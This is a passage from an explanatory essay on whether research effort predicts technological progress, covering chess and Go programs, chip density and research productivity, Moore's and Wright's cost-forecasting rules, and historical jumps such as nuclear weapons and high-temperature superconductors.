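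Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests predicts progress. A model that included the tests fitted the data significantly better than one that ignored them (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the data and used them to predict the rest, the model with tests was only slightly more accurate. They warn that progress may also increase the number of tests, since volunteers may give more computer time when the project seems promising.

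A count of tests also leaves out effort made elsewhere. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a type of neural network that the programmer Yu Nasu had introduced two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The Fishtest figures include none of his work. Robert Houdart wrote Houdini alone, but he credited two open-source programs, Stockfish and IPPOLIT, with many of the ideas that made it strong. Counting only Houdart's hours would make the return on effort look far too high.

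### Forecasting the defeat of the world champion

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. A simple trend in program ratings would have predicted the date to within about three years. AI Impacts uses a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives a program of 1957 a rating of about 800, and Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2,000, which is an average gain of 52 points a year. A forecaster in 1980 who extended that line to the champion's rating at the time, a little over 2,700, would have predicted that a program would match the champion in about 1994. The line reaches Kasparov's 1997 rating of about 2,800 in about 1995.

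Part of this accuracy is luck. Moravec gave no source for the early rating, and a six-game match is a poor measure of which player is stronger. In 1994 the computer scientist L. Stephen Coles calculated a slower gain of about 40 points a year since 1960. At that rate, a program rated 2,000 in 1980 would have reached Kasparov's level in about 2000.

The forecaster also had to specify the type of computer. The Swedish list, which covers programs on ordinary hardware, begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1,631. At 50 points a year, such programs would have reached 2,800 in about 2007. Shredder 9 passed human level in 2005, according to the 2021 post, so this forecast was about two years late for home computers and ten years late for Deep Blue. IBM had built special chess chips and used hundreds of them at once, which put its machine years ahead of anything a chess player could buy.

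Thompson's forecast relied more directly on effort. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*, Belle won its first computer championship in 1978 with a search of eight levels and earned the title of master five years later. Thompson later recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s, which suggested that a program could compete for the world title once it searched 12 or 13 levels. Searching four more levels requires about 1,300 times the speed. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue examined about 200 million, or 1,250 times as many.

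That was an excellent forecast of the effort required, but it did not include a date. A factor of 1,300 is a little over ten doublings, so a machine with Belle's design would have become fast enough in about 2004 if computers doubled in speed every two years, or in 1998 or 1999 if they doubled every eighteen months. Deep Blue arrived earlier because IBM chose to spend more on a single machine, which Thompson's experiments could not have predicted.

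Experts who relied on judgement did worse, at least at first. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½ (*Chess and Informatics*, lecture slides). In December 1989 he lost all four games of a match against the computer Deep Thought (*ComputerChess History*). The line of 52 points a year reaches 2,400, a typical rating for an International Master, in about 1988.

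### Go before AlphaGo

Go was much harder for programs than chess because it has far more legal moves and nobody had found a good formula for judging a position. In 1990 Thompson wrote of the hope that Go might become the "Drosophila of artificial intelligence", meaning the standard test case, which chess had failed to become.

Players of unequal strength can even up a game of Go by letting the weaker one place extra stones on the board before the start. Each stone is worth about one rank for amateurs. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but progress in single events was uneven. The Ing Challenge offered prizes for beating strong young players with smaller and smaller handicaps. The handicap that the best program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but at another point it did not fall for three years.

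The best programs before AlphaGo judged a position by playing out many partly random games from it and counting how many each side won. In Grace's data, each doubling of computing power, which let programs play more of these games, added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as programs got faster. In the middle of the range, a program had about a 65 percent chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power. Hardware again seemed to account for about half of all progress. Individuals, pairs or small university groups wrote most of the programs.

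### What AlphaGo changed

AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

AlphaGo still searched ahead, but it had learned which moves to consider and how to judge a position. DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate the moves of strong human players. It then had the network play against versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from any position. The search used both networks, so it could ignore most legal moves and did not have to rely only on random games to judge positions.

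Few people expected a Go program to beat a professional so soon. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, suggested in 2014 that beating a top professional might take another ten years. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo described the program's win over a professional as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away.

A calculation from past returns would have given a similar answer. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and AlphaGo, running on one powerful machine, was rated 2,890, about the same as Fan Hui. (These Go ratings are not comparable with chess ratings.) If each doubling of computing power added 100 points and took two years, hardware would have added 50 points a year. If software added another 50, a program like Crazy Stone would have taken nearly ten years to close the 961-point gap.

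The trend in stones suggested an earlier date. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, an elderly former champion, with a handicap of four stones. At a gain of one stone a year, a program would have needed no handicap against him by about 2017, which is close to when programs passed the best humans. Ishida was an easier opponent than Ke Jie, though, and a forecast for beating Ke Jie would probably have been a year or more later. The two extrapolations were both reasonable but differed by most of a decade, and the one based on elapsed time was more accurate than the one based on the return to computing power.

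DeepMind also measured how AlphaGo's strength varied with hardware, which helps to show how much of the jump came from extra computing power. The single-machine version used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors (chips that suit neural networks). A version that ran across many machines used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and was rated 3,140, which was 250 points higher. The hardware had doubled about four and a half times, so each doubling added about 55 points, fewer than the 100 or so that Grace reported for earlier programs. The larger version was 1,211 points stronger than Crazy Stone, and the move from one machine to many explains only about a fifth of that lead.

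Better ideas account for only part of the remaining four-fifths. Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors and no graphics processors, so even the smaller AlphaGo had more computing power. DeepMind had also trained the networks on 50 graphics processors for about four weeks before these games. The paper lists twenty authors, while a typical Go program was the work of one or two people. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, later argued that AlphaGo was not much of a surprise given the increase in hardware, data and effort.

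He may be right, but nobody could have used the earlier returns to make a forecast from that increase. Those returns were for computing power used during a game, while AlphaGo also used computing power to learn before the game, which no strong Go program had done on a comparable scale. DeepMind's paper gave no budget, so the return on money remains unknown.

The gains in later versions are even harder to attribute to the hardware used during play. In October 2017 DeepMind introduced a version that had learned entirely from games against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

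DeepMind then used self-play to train a chess program, AlphaZero. AI Impacts reads its rating in 2017 as just below 3,500, from a small chart with unclear labels, while the best program on the Swedish list stood at 3,529 in 2019. Self-play had produced a huge jump in Go, but progress in chess stayed roughly on trend. One likely reason is that the gain from a new method depends partly on how poor the old one was. Chess programmers had spent decades improving their formulas for judging positions, whereas Go programmers had never found a good one.

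### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the figure for Go at more than 30 years.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| First program to play the whole game | about 1957 | 1968 |
| Level of a human beginner | 1957 or earlier | before 1987 |
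| Above the best human | 2006 | 2017 |
| From beginner to above the best human | about 49 years | more than 30 years |

The starting date for chess is weakly supported because it depends on Moravec's chart. A chart by Coles shows a machine rated above 1,000 as early as about 1950, which would make the crossing longer. The end date depends on how superhuman play is defined. AI Impacts chose 2006 because the program Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2,902, above Kasparov's record of 2,851. But a 51-point lead gives an expected score of only 57 percent, and the two ratings came from different groups of opponents. AI Impacts' own history of chess AI dates superhuman play to Deep Blue's win in 1997, and by that definition the crossing took 40 years.

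The start is even less certain for Go, since early programs seldom played in human tournaments and their ratings are informed guesses. Grace argues for the end date indirectly, because three games against Ke Jie were not enough to prove that AlphaGo was better than he was. But the October 2017 version won 89 percent of its games against the one he had faced, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. It was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless he was more than 360 points stronger than a program that had beaten him.

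That reasoning depends on the assumption that a single number can describe playing strength, which isn't always true. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another computer had found to exploit its mistakes. The losing program was rated far above any human, but it had a weakness that ordinary opponents did not test.

For chess it is also possible to estimate when machines passed the average player. The line of 52 points a year reaches 1,500 in about 1970, and programs were already beating club players in the 1960s. Machines therefore took roughly 13 years to go from beginner to average, and another 27 to 36 years to pass the best human, depending on whether one stops at 1997 or 2006. The second stage took longer mainly because it covered more ground. About 1,400 points separate an average player from the best, compared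 with 700 between a beginner and an average player. (Programs have crossed the human range much faster on some other tasks.)

### Chess programs today

Chess programs have kept improving since they passed the best humans. The top rating on the Swedish list was 3,558 in July 2020, 676 points above Carlsen's record rating. If the two scales were comparable, Carlsen could expect to score about 2 points in 100 games against the top program. Stockfish had reached at least version 19 by October 2026, according to the references in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026).

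Stockfish now combines two approaches that once competed, judging positions with a neural network and searching millions of them every second. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, which describes a computer speed test that runs Stockfish, explains that the network can update most of its calculation after each move instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to use in such a large search.

Extra speed may no longer help the best programs much in ordinary games. In the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass claims that doubling the speed once added about 70 Elo points and now adds almost none. He offers no measurements, but the claim fits the shrinking returns in the earlier experiments. Two very strong programs usually draw from the normal starting position, and a faster computer cannot gain many points when nearly every game is a draw.

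Stockfish's developers reduce this problem by starting many test games from positions that favour one side. *Useful data* reports one such test, in which they made Stockfish 15.1 find the two best moves in each position instead of just the best, leaving it less time for each. Its strength fell by 97 points, so more computing power still improved its play, at least in unbalanced positions.

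## Computer chips: more research for the same rate of progress

Chess programmers got about half of their progress from faster computers, and computers became faster because chipmakers fit more transistors, the switches that carry out calculations, onto each chip. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead. That version of Moore's law held for decades, but chipmakers needed more and more research to keep up the pace.

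### Eighteen times as many researchers

Companies report what they spend on research, but seldom how many people work on a particular problem. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates an "effective number of researchers" by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that rising salaries don't count as extra effort. By 2014, doubling the density of chips in the usual time took more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s.

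"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of transistor density divided by the number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, the growth rate barely changed while the number of researchers rose about eighteenfold, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving every ten years. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research productivity in raising yields fell by about 5 percent a year, halving roughly every 14 years. In medicine, years of life saved per scientific publication or clinical trial showed a similar decline for cancer and heart disease.

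Forecasting chip density from gain per researcher would have worked badly. A forecaster in 1971 might have known that the number of researchers would grow steadily to 18 times its level by 2014, and assumed that each would keep contributing as much as before. That forecaster would have predicted about 126 doublings of density, with the last ones taking about 40 days each. Density actually doubled about 21 times, or once every two years, so a forecaster who ignored effort and assumed that constant rate would have been right.

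That second forecast benefits from hindsight, though, since Moore did not settle on a doubling every two years until 1975. His original trend of a doubling every year would have predicted 43 doublings, twice the actual number. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes a doubling time that lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years. The trend also looks less steady in other measures. According to *Measuring Moore's Law*, the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year on average for as long as the law continued, but prices of the best-selling types of chip show a more recent slowdown. Microprocessor performance improved very quickly in the late 1990s, but the rate of improvement dropped sharply after 2000.

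### Whether ideas really became harder to find

In a short comment, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word. Bloom and colleagues compare a percentage growth rate with a plain number of researchers, and the comment questions why that should be the benchmark. The objection matters because other combinations give quite different results for the same chips.

| Ratio | Change between 1971 and 2014 |
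|---|---|
| Growth rate of density per researcher | fell about 18-fold |
| Transistors added to a given area each year, per researcher | rose about 160,000-fold |
| Doublings of density per doubling of researchers | stayed at about 5, if both grew at steady rates |

Counting added transistors gives a rise because each doubling adds twice as many as the one before. The last ratio is r, the returns to research effort. At about 5, it is far above the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, and it shows no sign of failure. A steady r does not mean that new ideas were as easy to find as the old ones, however. It means only that the supply of researchers grew fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. (Research on AI algorithms has diminishing returns of its own.)

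The law of motion that defines r also gives a rough estimate of how density would have grown without the extra researchers. Suppose λ is 1, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at any given density. The figures above then imply a β of about 0.19. If chipmakers had kept the number of researchers at its 1971 level, density would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of 21, and each doubling would by then have taken nearly eight years.

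Nobody can check that estimate against the history of chips, because the number of researchers never stopped growing. The record fits just as well with the view that chip density depends only on time, so forecasters have turned to other technologies to separate the effect of research from the effect of time.

### Moore's rule and Wright's rule

Economists and engineers have generalised the two views into a pair of forecasting rules for the cost of almost any product. Moore's rule, named after his law, makes cost depend only on time:

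cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is the time in years, B is a constant, and m sets how fast the cost falls. If m is 0.105, for example, the product becomes 10 percent cheaper every year, no matter how much anyone spends on it.

Wright's rule comes from the engineer Theodore Wright, who wrote in 1936 about the cost of building aeroplanes. It makes cost depend on cumulative production, x, which is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

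cost = B × x^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 19 percent. The exponent is also an elasticity, since 1 percent more cumulative production lowers the cost by about w percent.

Of the two rules, Wright's is closer to forecasting from effort. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes cumulative production as a stand-in for the effort put into a product, on the theory that people learn by making things. The match is imperfect because a company can make millions of units without doing any research, or do years of research before it sells one. But manufacturers usually know how much they have produced, even though they seldom know how much thought went into it.

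### The test on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested Moore's rule, Wright's rule and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, chemicals, solar panels and beer. They had between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for each technology. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted each rule only to the data from before some past year, then forecast the cost in all the later years.

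Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's rule made the best forecasts, with Moore's rule close behind. On their fitted error curve, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of rule, which made little difference. A rule that combined time with cumulative production used the most information and matched past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

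The contest was close because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production grows as

x = A × e^(gt)

then time and the logarithm of production rise together in a straight line. Replacing t in Moore's rule with its value in terms of x turns it into Wright's rule, with

w = m / g

Sahal had pointed this out earlier, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed that the exponents they measured clustered tightly around m/g. A forecaster with such data therefore cannot tell whether production lowered the cost or both just changed over time.

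The two rules give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose a product's cost has fallen by 10 percent a year while its cumulative production doubled every two years, so that each doubling came with a 19 percent fall in cost. Both rules fit this history equally well. If cumulative production then starts taking four years to double, the cost after eight years would be 43 percent of today's under Moore's rule, but 66 percent under Wright's rule, since production would have doubled only twice.

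This limits what the test can show about effort. The test found that the costs of many technologies followed a regular path, which is encouraging for forecasting. But it does not show that knowing the effort improves forecasts much, or that a sudden increase in effort would speed up progress.

### Putting error bars on a forecast

A forecast of cost is of little use without some idea of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supply one by treating Moore's rule as a random walk with drift:

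log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock is the difference between a given year's change and that average, and K is its standard deviation, or typical size. The logarithms are natural, so a change of −0.10 means a fall of about 10 percent. After a bad year, the cost does not tend to return to the old trend line, so every later forecast has to start from the higher cost.

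If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ (tau) years ahead, the variance of the error is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from the shocks, which accumulate year by year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, since a small error in the slope of a line becomes a large one further along. A longer record (higher m) shrinks only the second term.

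Farmer and Lafond tested the method with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. They attribute this to shocks that persist, so that one bad year tends to follow another. When they corrected for this, the predicted errors were close to the real ones. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. They did not model sudden breaks in a trend, but any breaks in the 53 histories contributed to the errors they measured.

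For example, they used data up to 2013, when a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, to forecast the cost in 2030, 17 years later. The previous 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15.

1. The central forecast is a change of 17 × −0.10 = −1.7 in the logarithm. This multiplies the price by 0.18, for a price of about $0.15.
2. The expression in brackets is 17 + 17²/33, or about 25.8. Multiplying it by K² gives a variance of 0.58.
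3. The correction for runs of shocks raises the variance to about 1.07, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.03.
4. A change of 1.03 in the logarithm is a factor of 2.8. There is therefore about a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42.
5. For the price not to fall at all, the result would have to be 1.7 above the central forecast, or 1.65 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 5 percent.

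The same calculation gives a rough margin of error for dates. The standard deviation of 1.03 equals about ten years of normal progress for solar panels, so a forecast of when their price would reach some target could easily be off by a decade. Transistors were more predictable. Using 38 years of data, Farmer and Lafond put their drift at −0.50 and their K at 0.24, which gives a margin of only about three years for a forecast 17 years ahead. For memory chips, with a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38, the margin is nearly six years. Transistors had larger shocks than solar panels, but their cost fell five times as fast, so a setback of a given size took less time to make up.

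This method uses no information about effort, so it is a useful baseline for forecasts that do. However, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. The method's error bars therefore apply to technologies that already have a record of improvement, and may be too narrow for a new one.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds comparable error bars to Wright's rule and compares the two sets of forecasts. In the great majority of cases, both rules were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's rule did slightly better overall. Its advantage was clearest in the longest forecasts, but there were too few of those for this to be strong evidence.

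### What wartime production showed

Data from the Second World War help separate the effects of production and time on cost, which is usually hard because the two rise together. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) points out that the needs of the battlefield largely determined how many weapons the United States ordered. In peacetime, by contrast, a falling price attracts more buyers, so high production can be a result of low cost as well as a cause. Wartime production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it did not follow the smooth exponential growth that makes Moore's and Wright's rules equivalent.

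They assembled three sets of data. The first had 152 monthly records of the labour needed to build ships, aircraft and vehicles. The second gave the fall in unit cost for more than 500 military products, partly from a munitions handbook they found in the US National Archives. The third had price indices for ten categories of military contract.

One of the vehicles was Ford's M-20 armoured car. Ford began making it in May 1943 and was producing 400 a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944. The labour needed for each car kept falling even then. If economies of scale had been the main cause, labour per car should have risen again when output dropped. The continued fall fits the idea that experience reduced the labour needed, although evidence from a single product is not enough to rule out the passage of time as the cause.

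Across all three datasets, Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in cost about equally to experience with the product and to a general trend over time. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Effort therefore seems to lower costs, but only about half as much as a forecaster would infer by applying Wright's rule to an ordinary record. In the earlier example of a product whose production slows, an even split would leave the cost after eight years at 53 percent of today's, compared with 43 percent under Moore's rule and 66 percent under Wright's.

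There are reasons to treat the even split with caution. It is an average, and costs fell sharply with experience for some products and hardly at all for others. "Experience" also covers anything that grows with production, including research and new machinery. An earlier study of Liberty ships, American cargo ships from the same war, found that extra machinery and equipment explained most of the gain in output per worker. Another study, of the Boeing plant that made B-17 bombers, found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car, but Lafond and colleagues report that the Boeing result does not hold across their wider data.

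The wartime results may also be a poor guide to new designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright studied only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) compared time with measures of effort and concluded that Moore's rule describes long-term progress better when the data cover many designs. Wright's rule may suit a single design made in one factory, but a new generation of chips is a new design, and so is a new AI model. Past production is probably a weaker guide to the next gain in chips or AI than it was for armoured cars.

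### Newer tests, and what happens when growth slows

Researchers have not settled which rule is better. *Technological knowledge progress* tested the same rules on 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017 and found mixed evidence. The test was loose because it measured experience by national income per person rather than by the output of any one product.

Solar power may soon provide a better test of the two rules. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still regard Moore's and Wright's rules as the two best statistical methods for forecasting average costs worldwide, and call the choice between them an open question. The rules have agreed so far because the world has installed solar panels at an exponentially growing rate. This cannot last, since at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about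 2036. Under Moore's rule, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's rule, combined with plausible scenarios in which installation slows, it would cost $12 to $15, or 50 to almost 90 percent more. But this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

For wind power, Baumgärtner and Farmer found that dividing the cost into parts mattered more than the choice of rule. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have shown no lasting fall in almost three decades of data. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the same percentage fall in turbine costs saves less each year. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about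 $35, even if turbines keep improving at the old rate.

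## Sudden jumps in other technologies and the years between milestones

The rules used to forecast the cost of chips and solar panels assume that a technology will keep improving much as it did before. But some technologies have improved more in one step than in the previous hundred years. A forecaster who relies on past returns on effort needs to know how often such jumps happen and whether the earlier returns gave any sign of them.

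### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts searched history for such steps, which it calls discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures each one by how many years early it came:

size of jump = (gain over the last record / usual gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate.

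The method needs a good deal of judgement. According to AI Impacts (2019), a researcher decides whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential, when it began, and whether the new point departs from it clearly enough for the jump to be called "robust". Jumps of a hundred years or more are called "large".

A jump can equal many years of earlier progress simply because the old trend was slow. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liners. At the rate ships had been getting faster, that gain would have taken 351 years. The number of years also depends on the curve assumed for the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The hyperbola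 fits the earlier ships better, but it implies ships of unlimited size by about 1870.

### The ten largest clear jumps

AI Impacts examined 37 or 38 trends, depending on which of its counts one uses, and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Date | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
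| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | more than 100 |
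| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports another five events that caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too noisy or too short to be sure that these were real jumps. Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. After the printing press, for example, the output of books began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, but it did not jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time that penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely.

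About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That figure is probably far too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching the web for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, the average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any one year.

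Effort explains some of the jumps, but nobody could have predicted that effort from a record of past returns. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* largely because he thought a giant ship was a good idea. It ran at a loss, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, may have been feasible for some time before the German army wanted a weapon with such long range and poor accuracy. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic and put in much of his own money. Grace suggests that his persistence may have changed the date of fast transatlantic communication by years.

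The jump from the 1919 flight had a different cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so their speed did not count towards the record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record rose in a single jump that reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement.

The intercontinental missile was much the same, and Grace argues that an attentive observer could have predicted its jump in speed. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, while the fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list of Atlantic crossings managed 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, so the first one with enough range was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Predicting this required knowing the trend in rockets and some physics, so a forecaster who had studied only the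 returns on building faster aircraft would have missed it.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the rate of return before a jump is also a poor guide to the rate after it.

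### Sempere's base rate

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, which were not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each technology and judged whether it had ever advanced suddenly. His table, in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, lists 19 technologies with a plausible jump, 13 with a possible one and 18 that probably had none. He rated the jump as big for 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent.

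Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his measurements are weaker because he relied mostly on encyclopaedia articles and his own judgement. He guessed that closer study would confirm about a third of the big jumps as large and robust, or 4 technologies in 50. Commenters disputed some of his other examples. He had listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that later made integrated circuits possible. One commenter replied that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors. Another said that the number of calculations a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

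The argument over the transistor is about which measure to use, and the same problem affects AI Impacts' list. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than a ship for a short message, but slower for one of more than about 1,400 words. Critics of the approach complain that a researcher with enough measures to choose from can make almost any invention look gradual or sudden.

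Grace answers that some measures deserve more weight because people care more about them. If many people are trying to improve something, they will usually find the small improvements first, so progress should be steadier. Her data offer some support for this, since the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. On that reasoning, a forecast of overall usefulness should be safer than a forecast of one impressive feature. But people can misjudge which feature will matter.

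### Nuclear weapons

Conventional explosives took roughly a thousand years to go from about half the energy of TNT per unit of mass to about twice, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per unit of mass as TNT, another eleven doublings. At the earlier pace, these would have taken more than 5,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at that pace.

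The bomb also took extraordinary effort. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it, took three years (Park, 2023, *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*). Estimates of its cost range from $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and about 90 percent of that went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. Grace presumes that this was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research, but she has no figure for that spending, so there is no earlier ratio of progress to effort to test. Such a ratio would in any case have described chemical explosives, which release far less energy per unit of mass than nuclear fission.

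The jump disappears if the measure is energy per dollar.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| TNT | about $10,400 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of producing one more | about $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bomb, including development | about $111,000 |

These figures are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, nuclear weapons were not obviously a cheaper source of explosive energy than TNT, and they cost about ten times as much when development is included. A forecaster who followed only the cost of explosive energy would not have been surprised in 1945, but would have missed the main military change, that one aircraft could now do the work of a large fleet.

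Earlier work on explosives gave no warning of nuclear weapons. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) notes that only a few years before the first bombs, even physicists did not generally believe they were possible. The United States tried to build one almost as soon as it realised it could, as AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out, so there was no long period in which governments knew about the bomb but found it too expensive.

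Physics did provide a warning of the atomic bomb, though only a short one. Once scientists understood nuclear fission, they could use measurements of atomic masses to calculate roughly how much energy a bomb might release, before anyone had built one. One commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* contrasts this with the steam engine. Thomas Savery built the first commercial one in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the theory of how efficient such an engine can be until 1824. In the 126 years between, engineers had to improve engines mostly by trial and error, and earlier engines were the best guide to the next one.

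### High-temperature superconductors

In superconductor research, very little effort preceded a jump. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23.3 kelvin in 1973, then stayed there for 13 years. Physicists generally thought the accepted theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin.

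*Perovskite-Type Oxides*, the Nobel lecture by Bednorz and Müller (1987), describes how they broke the record for the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. In the late summer of 1983, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, they began testing oxides instead of metal alloys, though few others took oxides seriously as candidates. For much of the project they borrowed another group's instruments in the evenings. Their nickel compounds failed, and by 1985 they wondered whether the superconductor they were looking for existed. Late that year Georg Bednorz read a French paper about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. He made some in a day, measured it in January 1986, and saw its resistance drop suddenly at 11 kelvin. Within two weeks he and Alex Müller had raised that temperature to 35 kelvin.

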